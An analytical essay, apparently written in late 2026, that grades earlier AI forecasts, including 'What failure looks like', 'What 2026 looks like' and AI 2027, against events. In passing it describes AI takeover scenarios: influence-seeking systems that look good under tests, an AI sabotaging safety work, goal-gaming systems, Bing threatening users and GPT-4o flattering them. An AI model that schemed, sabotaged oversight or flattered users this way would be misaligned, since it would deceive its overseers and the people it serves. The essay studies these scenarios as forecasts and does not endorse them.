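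The scenarios in six of the other rows then came true within about three years. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The report had said this trick might "eventually" be possible. Later that year Google announced that an AI agent had found an exploitable flaw in widely used database software. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and decide how much to demand from each. That November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for most of the work in attacks on about 30 targets.

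The abilities the report warned about arrived later than it predicted, mainly because it focused on the wrong methods. It expected attackers to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, for example by changing harmful software until antivirus programs miss it. The abilities mostly came from language models instead, which became widely available only three months before the report's five-year forecast period ended. In February 2023, as that period ended, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions because people were sending in so many machine-written stories. The report had predicted a flood of junk like this, though these senders wanted money and had no political aim.

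The paper offered its scenarios as plausible illustrations, not as predictions that all of them would happen by 2023, and warned that some might not occur even if they became possible. It also said that opposition from key states made a strong ban on autonomous weapons unlikely in the near term, which was correct and remained true at the Geneva talks in 2026.

### What WannaCry and the 2016 election distorted

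WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017, locked their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. The name WannaLaugh and the ransom of 300 euros were almost certainly modeled on it. The workshop took place three months before the attack, so someone must have added these details while writing. The underlying ideas were older, since blackmail by software dates from 1989, and in 2003 somebody released a worm that was meant to remove the Blaster worm but caused trouble of its own.

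WannaCry was good evidence that one flaw could shut down computers around the world, but it collected only about $140,000, which made it a poor guide to how criminals would make money. Ransomware gangs increasingly chose large organizations that could pay a lot, such as Colonial Pipeline, which supplied much of the fuel on the US East Coast and paid $4.4 million in 2021. By copying the last big attack, the authors predicted an epidemic among ordinary phone owners while criminals were moving toward larger targets. The text doesn't show whether they misjudged where ransomware was heading or wanted a name that readers would recognize.

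The 2016 election probably had a stronger influence. The paper cites the bots that tried to sway voters and the hacking of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and its scenarios for fake video are about state leaders. It deserves credit for anticipating deepfakes, because its authors had written about fake videos before the first deepfakes appeared in late 2017. Those first deepfakes put women's faces into pornography, which the paper treats as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. In 2019 a company called Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos it could find online and classified 96% as pornographic. The most common harm had already been in the news in 2017, when most attention was on elections.

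The report also omits attacks that use hidden instructions. It discusses attackers who corrupt the data an AI system learns from, but with language models it is often easier to hide a command in a web page or email and wait for the system to read it. None of the scenarios involves an engineered plague, although Joy had worried about that danger in 2000.

### GPT-2 and synthetic news

Brundage and colleagues had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their results. OpenAI, where three of the report's authors worked when it came out, did so in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, but held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019)). Fear of fake news stories was a main reason, according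 to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019, from the smallest in February, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the largest in November, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company spaced out the releases to give people time to study the risks of each size before the next one.

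In November OpenAI reported what it and its partners had found about GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91 and the next size down scored 6.72, and OpenAI cited this small gap as a reason to release the largest version. Another group retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

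That last finding could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that nine months was too short. GPT-2 also tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, so a propagandist had little reason to prefer it to a cheap human writer. The delay also had limits, since two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the largest model in August, before OpenAI did.

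OpenAI was right to expect that generated text would become harder to detect as models grew. In 2023 it withdrew a later detector for being too inaccurate. People judged GPT-2 mainly as a source of fake news, and so overlooked a more important ability that OpenAI had announced at the same time. The model could do a little translation, summarizing and question answering, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. A much better version of this ability made ChatGPT useful.

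### A scenario with almost no news in it

In March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like*. It describes two ways that people could lose control to machines, and it names no country, company, incident or date.

In the first scenario, people use machine learning to pursue goals they can measure, which gradually replace the goals they care about. Police departments want less crime but can more easily measure reported crime, so their systems learn to suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies' systems raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People fix the problems they notice until the systems become too complicated to understand, and then they have to automate the fixing too. Many people sense a problem, but others are getting richer, and there may never be a moment when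 everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second scenario is more violent. Training selects whatever behavior scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because that helps it gain influence, and tests for good behavior might only teach it to look good. Such systems could remain useful for years. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some of them to malfunction, the failures spread, and the systems stop cooperating because they have more to gain by protecting their own position.

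Christiano wrote that none of these concerns was new and that any precise vision of catastrophe was bound to be unlikely. His opening example, in which someone tests ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, comes closest to the news of the period. It may have been influenced by the 2016 US election, but the argument works just as well with the police example.

Leaving out the news protected the essay from the kind of mistake that spoiled WannaLaugh. Christiano also assumed that many organizations would use AI throughout the economy before any disaster, which fits the years since better than Bostrom's single project. But both of the essay's stories are still unresolved, and it is hard to say what would count against them. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users looks like a small case of the first story. It doesn't show that society is losing control, and the essay gives no date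 by which that should happen. Brundage and colleagues made more visible errors partly because they offered more claims that readers could check.

### Chatbots for everyone

None of these scenarios described what most people would come to know as AI, a chatbot that anyone can talk to about anything. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and by 2025 it had hundreds of millions of users a week. Brundage and colleagues expected convincing chatbots, but as a tool for fraudsters to win victims' trust. In *Slaughterbots* the public appears only as targets. Bostrom thought that a machine able to understand language as well as an adult would probably be able to do everything else people can, or come very close. The chatbots of 2023 wrote fluent English but still failed at much ordinary office work.

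This left out harms from ordinary use, such as students who stop doing their own work, lonely people who become dependent on a machine, and users whose delusions a chatbot encourages. There had been clues. Bostrom mentions ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Some of its users had confided in it. Microsoft's Xiaoice, a chatbot companion launched in China in 2014, soon had millions of users. The film *Her* (2013) is about a man who falls in love with a talking operating system.

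## 2021: a year-by-year forecast written during the pandemic

Christiano's two stories had no dates or figures, which made them hard to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small nonprofit, thought such stories were useful but needed more detail. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which narrates the years 2022 to 2026 and gives training costs, model sizes and the next president. Those years are now almost over, other people have graded the essay, and Kokotajlo has explained many of his choices, so we can check it more closely than any earlier scenario.

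### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year, a method forecasters call conditioning. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future. He found the work hard, and sometimes kept a step that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, but challenged any critic to produce something from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

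Basing each year's forecast on the year before keeps the author from shaping the middle years to fit a chosen ending, but it also carries present concerns into later years. The 2022 chapter starts from the news of 2021, the 2023 chapter starts from 2022, and nothing new enters unless the author chooses to add a surprise. In the essay, the first major use of AI persuasion is against vaccine hesitancy in 2022. Political campaigns use it heavily by 2024, and by 2026 it pervades whole regions of the internet. Kokotajlo calls these effects "natural extensions of trends that had been ongoing for years".

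An invented example shows why this is risky. Suppose a political trend has a 75% chance of continuing in any given year. Continuation is always the most likely next step, so a careful author predicts it for each of the next five years. But the chance that the trend lasts all five years is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. For a steadier trend, with a 95% chance each year, it is about 77%. An author who took equal care over both trends could still forecast the steadier one fairly reliably and the other poorly.

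The published essay also ends before its catastrophe. Kokotajlo later explained in a comment that AI takes over in his unfinished chapter on 2027, which he found difficult and confusing to write. People who have graded the essay have therefore graded only the events leading up to the takeover, and whether AI will take over is still an open question.

### What came from the summer of 2021

| Element | News by August 2021 | Earlier appearance | Outcome |
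|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuasion gets its first big use against vaccine hesitancy in 2022 | Slowing vaccinations in the US | None likely | Wrong: no such campaign came to light |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open, then returns in 2026 | A shortage that was stopping car production | Yes: the industry has long swung between shortage and glut | Wrong for 2024, right for 2026 |
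| The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs by 2024 | US limits on sales to Huawei | Yes: the trade war that began in 2018 | Right: broad US controls came even sooner, in October 2022 |
| Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election | Her first months as vice president | Yes: she ran for president in 2019 | Partly right: she ran and lost |
| Russia uses language models to produce cheap propaganda | A think-tank report that May on GPT-3 and disinformation | Yes: Brundage and colleagues in 2018 | Partly right: it happened, on a smaller scale than in the story |
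| Online platforms censor more every year | Bans on Donald Trump, rules on Covid misinformation | Yes: a decade of arguments over moderation | Wrong for the big American platforms |
| The internet splits into left, right, Chinese and Russian territories | Apple, Google and Amazon dropping Parler, a conservative network | Yes: older warnings of a "splinternet" | Wrong within the US, partly right for Russia and China |
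| Rules against AI propaganda are a badly enforced patchwork by 2026 | State laws on election deepfakes | Yes: Texas and California passed such laws in 2019 | Right |

The essay's account of 2026 draws on news from 2021. It has a "flashback" to a Biden spokesperson saying "You shouldn't be banned from one platform and not others". On July 16, 2021, three weeks before the essay came out, White House press secretary Jen Psaki had said this about people who spread misinformation. The winners of the story's 2026 boom include WallStreetBets, the online forum whose members had driven up GameStop's share price in January 2021.

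The fear of AI propaganda predates the events of 2021. Kokotajlo had published an essay on AI persuasion tools in November 2020, before the platforms banned Trump. The events of 2021 mostly influenced who is responsible for the propaganda in the story. In the American part, it is left-leaning technology companies and the conservatives who build their own internet in response.

Kokotajlo's own reading habits may also have shaped the forecast. He wrote that most Americans got their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit. After the AI researcher Katja Grace reminded him how many people over 40 rely on television, radio and print, he added a note conceding that this was probably an exaggeration. The exaggeration looks like availability bias. Collier's interview with him for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), reports that he still catches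 himself treating random commenters on Reddit as typical of the public.

### The technical forecasts

| Claim | Year in the story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | 2022 | Right: ChatGPT opened that November |
| The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn it back within about a year | 2023 | Roughly right: OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year |
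| The largest training run uses about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations | 2024 | Roughly right: Grok-2 used about 3×10²⁵ |
| Models write notes to themselves, but this doesn't work well | 2024 | Right about the method, too pessimistic about the date |
| The hype fades as chatbots run out of new users | 2024 | Wrong |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Roughly right, but it happened in 2022 |
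| Researchers tempt models into treachery, then argue about the results | 2025 | Right |
| Useful assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | Right, though the number was too low |
| Assistants get their skills by training on games | 2026 | Wrong |

Kokotajlo's forecast that models would write notes to themselves is probably the most impressive. A language model produces each piece of text in one quick pass, which he compared to a snap judgment. If it writes down its intermediate steps, later passes can use them, so the model can work through a longer problem. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Kokotajlo also expected developers to combine models that pass work to one another into what he called "bureaucracies," now known as agent frameworks.

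Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. A program that predicts text can be retrained to write it, then to write notes that help it reach better answers, and then to work with other copies of itself. He thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He projected model sizes by extending recent trends, with help from the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated how fast computing costs were falling.

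The forecast's game-playing agents came from the research news of the 2010s. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, other programs beat professionals at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2019. Kokotajlo expected developers to combine these methods with a language model and train it on Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate and betray each other. They would then add more games until they had a general assistant. Meta's Cicero did play Diplomacy about as well as strong human players in November 2022, against opponents who didn't know it was a machine. But developers made the assistants of 2025 mainly by training language models on math, coding and web research problems.

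This mistake seems to be a case of recency anchoring. The victories were good evidence that a program could learn long strategies by trial and error, a method developers did later apply to language models, but weaker evidence that developers would keep training AI on games. Researchers had liked games because a computer can run them cheaply and keep score automatically, which is also true of many coding problems. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" on the business side. Most video games require a model to process many images, which is expensive, and playing Minecraft with a customer wouldn't bring in much money.

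The essay's largest technical omission is programming. In June 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to complete programmers' code. Copilot was much more recent news than AlphaGo and turned out to be a better guide to what people would pay for, but the story offers little beyond an assistant that builds personal websites. Kokotajlo gave too much weight to an older line of research and too little to a product a few weeks old, so the latest headlines alone don't explain his forecast.

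In one case, the method led Kokotajlo to a question he had not taken from the news. Once his story had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, he realized that they would ask whether the chatbots had feelings, and he had to decide how the chatbots would answer. He predicted that flat denials would bore people and that companies would move toward more interesting answers. This was partly right, since Anthropic, for one, has avoided training its Claude models to deny having feelings. But Collier pointed out that Anthropic seemed to act from conviction rather than in response to customer demand, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

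### An hour of grading

Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, extracted 35 claims from the chapters on 2022 to 2024 and scored each for correctness and difficulty. Correctness was 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty ranged from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. The two scores are multiplied, for a maximum of 10, so an easy claim scores low even when it is correct.

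Seven of nine claims were right for 2022, five of ten for 2023, and seven of 16 for 2024, for a three-year total of 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. (Spicer's printed totals for partly right and wrong are each one too low.) Some decline is to be expected, since each year builds on the one before. The average was 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for the combined score, though the yearly counts imply 1.34 for correctness. An earlier study using the same scale gave the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 and 2.50. Spicer says the comparison isn't quite fair, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

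Spicer spent about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition, so they are a rough guide. One of the forecasts that impressed him most was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier counts it as partly wrong because some bigger ones appeared. Spicer first checked the forecast about computing power against a model that had used less than a tenth of the predicted amount, then switched to Grok-2 when a reader suggested it. He also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on another forecast. A stricter grader would probably still find a good record, but might not find that more than half the claims were right.

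The two claims that seemed furthest off to Spicer were that the hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would relieve the chip shortage that year. He found seven factories that had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. He also skimmed his scores and had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society.

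### Whether politics is just harder to forecast

In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. In 2021, he said, many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left and using moderation to influence public debate. He assumed that this would continue, that the companies would use AI to do it better, and that conservatives would leave for services of their own. Instead, some companies "basically switched sides", as he put it. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and loosened its rules, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking program.

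This is close to an admission of recency anchoring, and an earlier comment gives it some support. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote that he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda, "not sure why", and that perhaps he was just in a more optimistic mood. A worry that fades without a clear reason is one sign of recency anchoring. But he also linked to a critique of his views, so he may have been partly persuaded by argument.

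Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that politics is harder to forecast than AI progress. Nardo reviewed the essay's claims in December 2026 and found that the technical ones had held up but the political and cultural ones mostly hadn't. AI progress has followed fairly straight trend lines, and a forecaster who trusted them did well. There is no similar trend for predicting how a president or a party will behave. If that is right, the essay's political forecasts could have failed even if its author had weighed the news of 2021 perfectly.

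Nardo's count is less lopsided than it looks. The four misses are a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split by ideology, censorship and feeds that sort people into bubbles, and AI that shifts political views. In the forecast's storyline, each helps to cause the next, so they are nearer to one failure than to four. Nardo's list also leaves out two political forecasts that came true, the chip controls and the patchwork of rules. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that the United States still had no federal law on AI in elections after the 2026 midterms. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many ads that don't disclose their use of AI.

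The two political forecasts that succeeded extended trends that were already several years old: American restrictions on Chinese technology companies, and states passing their own rules when Congress didn't. The forecasts that failed extended a mood that had lasted about a year, so the difficulty of predicting politics doesn't fully explain the failures.

The technical forecasts show a similar split. Those about computing power and cost extended years of measurements and did well. The essay based its forecast that hype would fade on a recent disappointment, calling the excitement of 2023 "self-driving cars and drone delivery all over again". Even that comparison has aged badly, because by 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.

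A pattern like this is easy to find in a dozen or so claims once the results are in, so it is weak evidence. The direction of the errors is better evidence. Difficulty alone should produce errors in every direction, but the big political errors were all predictions of more of what 2021 already had. The difficulty of the subject probably made the political chapters likely to go wrong, and recency anchoring helps explain the direction of their errors.

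It is harder to judge how much Kokotajlo was at fault. He couldn't have known that Musk would buy Twitter, but he could have expected companies to try to get along with whoever won the 2024 election. He may well have given a reversal a decent chance, but a story that follows a single path can't show such probabilities.

### Whether the propaganda forecast was wrong or early

Kokotajlo predicted that AI propaganda would spread widely in 2024 and distort public debate by 2026. For that to happen, AI had to be able to change people's minds, someone had to use it to do so, and the propaganda had to reach enough people.

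AI can now change people's opinions about policy through text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It did this mainly by supplying more information. In a typical conversation it made about 37 checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

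In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did. However, the effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team surveyed again five to ten months later.

AI propaganda came later than Kokotajlo expected. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, concluded that 2024 was not "the AI election", and the experts it interviewed partly credited new laws and company safeguards. OpenAI, for example, had banned political campaigns from using its products. If the experts are right, earlier warnings may have helped make the forecast wrong.

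Campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms as in 2024, according to a count by the journalism institute Poynter, cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

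Foreign governments' propagandists were using the same tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a Chinese network that posed as Americans to campaign against new data centers.

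The spending figure shows that campaigns have adopted AI, but it is weak evidence of influence. It measures what campaigns paid to show the ads, and they would probably have spent much of that money on ordinary ads otherwise. Kokotajlo had also described something more sophisticated, in which a model uses measured changes in people's opinions to learn which content will shift them. Ads are also a weaker tool than conversation. In experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign ads.

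The essay also describes chatbots that "nudge" their users toward approved views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came close to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had a normal chatbot, and some of these people had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

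The eight weeks of nudging shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts are equivalent to moving about 1% and 21% of people to the other side. The smaller shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The main difficulty was finding a chance to deliver the message. After five weeks only a third of the nudged group had seen it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's app, but 40% of the group still never saw it. Those who did seem to have changed their opinions much less than people who had the open conversation. The nudged group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

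Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company that trained its model to persuade, as in Kokotajlo's story, might be more persuasive, and so might one that also controlled a news feed. But elections rarely come up in conversations with chatbots. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used one for information about the 2026 election.

Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to be adopted about two years earlier than it was, and so far he has been wrong about its effect. He told Collier that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone realizing it, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That is possible, but his forecast would still be wrong, because it had AI propaganda visibly reshaping politics by 2026.

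The incident most like Kokotajlo's story came two weeks before the midterms. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in a day and that researchers traced it to a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. Chatbots in Kokotajlo's story spread propaganda because their owners train them to, but Google's and Microsoft's seem to have repeated the lie because it was new and nobody had yet published a reliable rebuttal.

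## 2023 to 2026: ChatGPT, the US-China race and AI 2027

On May 30, 2023, six months after ChatGPT was released, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should rank among the world's priorities, along with large-scale dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to develop modern neural networks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

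Pandemics and nuclear war were both in the news. The World Health Organization had declared the Covid-19 emergency over on May 5, and Russia, at war in Ukraine, was preparing to station nuclear weapons in Belarus. But the 2008 collection that included Yudkowsky's chapter had already covered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord ranked all three in *The Precipice*, which he wrote before Covid. The pandemic probably made the comparison with AI easier to accept, since readers had just watched governments shut down whole countries.

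ChatGPT had more influence, mainly on the timing and on who signed. Hinton told the New York Times that May that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. That is a big revision after a few months of news, but a program that holds a conversation is much better evidence about AI than a war or a virus.

The statement describes no events, so there is little in it to check. The center gave the details three weeks later in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The paper sorts the dangers into deliberate misuse, races between companies or countries, accidents in careless organizations, and AI that escapes human control.

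Some of the examples in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" were only weeks old. In April 2023 somebody set up GPT-4 to act on its own, named the result ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. It posed no serious threat, but within three years software that pursues a goal through many steps had become one of the industry's main products. The paper also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users that February. For accidents and terrorism it went back much further, to Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its main example of a weapon choosing its own targets came from Libya in 2020 rather than from the war in Ukraine.

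### Aschenbrenner's Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He argued that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, that China would try to steal the technology, and that the US government would end up running its development.

The forecast about computing has been the most accurate. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind the leading models had been growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added about as much again. He extended the trend to clusters of chips drawing about one gigawatt in 2026, ten in 2028 and 100 in 2030. He also drew on press reports from March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion computer called Stargate. By 2026 several companies were building campuses of around a gigawatt. It is too early to judge the figures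 for 2028 and 2030, which are much harder to reach.

Aschenbrenner's warnings about espionage closely followed the news. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies, and Aschenbrenner retold how the man allegedly got the files out, by pasting them into a notes app and converting them to PDFs. By his own account, Aschenbrenner had already complained to OpenAI's board about weak security in 2023. He predicted that American labs would leak their most important discoveries to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 with no public evidence of such a theft, which proves little because skilled spies leave no evidence. Such knowledge spread more visibly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model much like OpenAI's o1, and published much of the method for building it.

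The essay uses the Manhattan Project as its model for what governments would do. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to suddenly start taking AI seriously, as it had with Covid in early 2020, and to launch a government project by 2027 or 2028, with the researchers in a secure facility. The film *Oppenheimer* had come out the previous summer, but Bostrom had already made the same comparison in 2014. In November 2025 the White House compared its Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, to the Manhattan Project. However, private companies still build and own the leading models.

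A 2026 evaluation of the essay left most of the analysis to an AI model, so its verdicts deserve little weight. One objection to the evaluation was that it underplayed the essay's claims about China. Those claims matter most here because the argument for hurrying depends on them. They also suited Aschenbrenner, who had just founded an investment firm focused on AI. Feigenbaum had been in a similar position when he warned about Japan in 1983.

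### AI 2027 and the news of early 2024

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, 2025, is the best-known scenario of the period. It describes how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. By early 2026, the company's AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%. China steals the next model in February 2027. By September, a system called Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and the company catches it sabotaging safety work. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending, they vote 6–4 to continue, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down, and a small group of people ends up in control of AI that obeys them.

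Kokotajlo and his colleagues used a method similar to his from 2021. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments, and got comments from more than 100 readers.

Some of the most important parts of AI 2027 were written a year before it was published. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview from August 2026, the forecaster Eli Lifland explained that he had written the first version in early 2024. OpenAI seemed to be ahead then, and the team gave OpenBrain a clear lead because they assumed this would probably continue. Close to publication, they could see other companies catching up, but they kept the lead because changing it would have affected every later chapter.

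Lifland now thinks they could have foreseen a close race. OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it started using huge amounts of computing power sooner, and its competitors could buy computing power too.

AI 2027 takes its year from Kokotajlo's median estimate, when the work began, for AI that outdoes people at everything. He thought such AI was as likely to arrive before 2027 as after it. His estimate had moved later by publication, but the year stayed because shifting the whole story by a year would have been a lot of work. At publication, the authors' medians for an earlier step, an AI that can replace the best programmers, ranged from 2028 to 2030. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable, put the chance of events moving as fast as they do in the story at about 20%.

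This is anchoring, and Lifland comes close to calling it that, though the obstacle seems to have been the work of rewriting more than any error of memory. Comparing *AI 2027* only with the headlines of spring 2025 would not reveal the anchoring.

The newest evidence had almost no influence on the date. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a graph of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. The website for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* uses the graph to explain why full automation of coding might come in early 2027. But in a reply to a reader under the scenario's Alignment Forum post, a co-author said they had formed their views and mostly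 finished writing before the graph came out.

### China, spies and the White House

| Element | News by April 2025 | Earlier appearance | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company leads by 3 to 9 months | OpenAI's position in early 2024 | Yes: Bostrom's single project | Wrong so far: the leaders are close |
| A Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind | DeepSeek's R1 | Yes, in general form: Japan in the 1980s | Roughly right |
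| China starts merging its AI labs in mid-2026 | Official praise for DeepSeek (inferred) | Yes: Aschenbrenner's government project, for the US | Wrong |
| The US restricts chips and smugglers supply China | Controls from 2022 onward | Yes: Kokotajlo's own 2021 essay | Partly right: the US also loosened some controls |
| OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centers by late 2025 | Stargate, January 2025 | Yes: press reports in March 2024 | Roughly right for the industry's growth |
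| China steals a model in February 2027 | The Google case | Yes: Aschenbrenner | Open |
| The White House takes AI seriously in early 2027 | Executives' closeness to President Trump | Yes: Aschenbrenner | Partly right: it began in spring 2026 |

DeepCent, the Chinese rival in AI 2027, is most likely based on DeepSeek, and its name presumably combines DeepSeek with Tencent. DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic in January 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that China had caught up, but AI 2027 rightly disagreed. It noted that R1 had followed a comparable OpenAI model by about a month, but argued that the real gap was wider because OpenAI must have had something similar in the laboratory for months. The scenario keeps DeepCent about six months behind because it is short of chips.

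AI 2027 was much worse at forecasting what the Chinese government would do. In the story, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026. Chinese AI companies begin sharing their discoveries, and within months a group led by DeepCent is using almost half of the country's AI computing power. A giant data center is built beside the Tianwan nuclear plant. By December 2026 nothing like this merger had happened, and China's leading models still came from competing companies.

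Recent news doesn't explain this mistake well. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met the founders of private technology companies, including DeepSeek's, and encouraged them to get on with business. But the plot depends on a strong China. Without the merger, DeepCent would fall too far behind to frighten anyone, and the committee would have less reason to keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 says it wasn't written to reach any particular ending, and the merger may simply reflect the reasoning that a government losing a race would pool its resources. American companies' fear of one another, which was already in the news, could have supplied the same pressure.

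The export controls in AI 2027 easily pass the earlier-appearance check, since Kokotajlo had predicted them before the broad controls of 2022. But in AI 2027 the controls only get tighter, and no official considers selling China more chips. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than those it could previously export, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

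The $100 billion figure in AI 2027 had been in the news since the first months of drafting, so it may not reflect the Stargate announcement. Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan, at the White House with OpenAI's chief executive ten weeks before publication. Lifland also recalled that the team did much of its forecasting of computing power early, and that those numbers were easy to adjust later.

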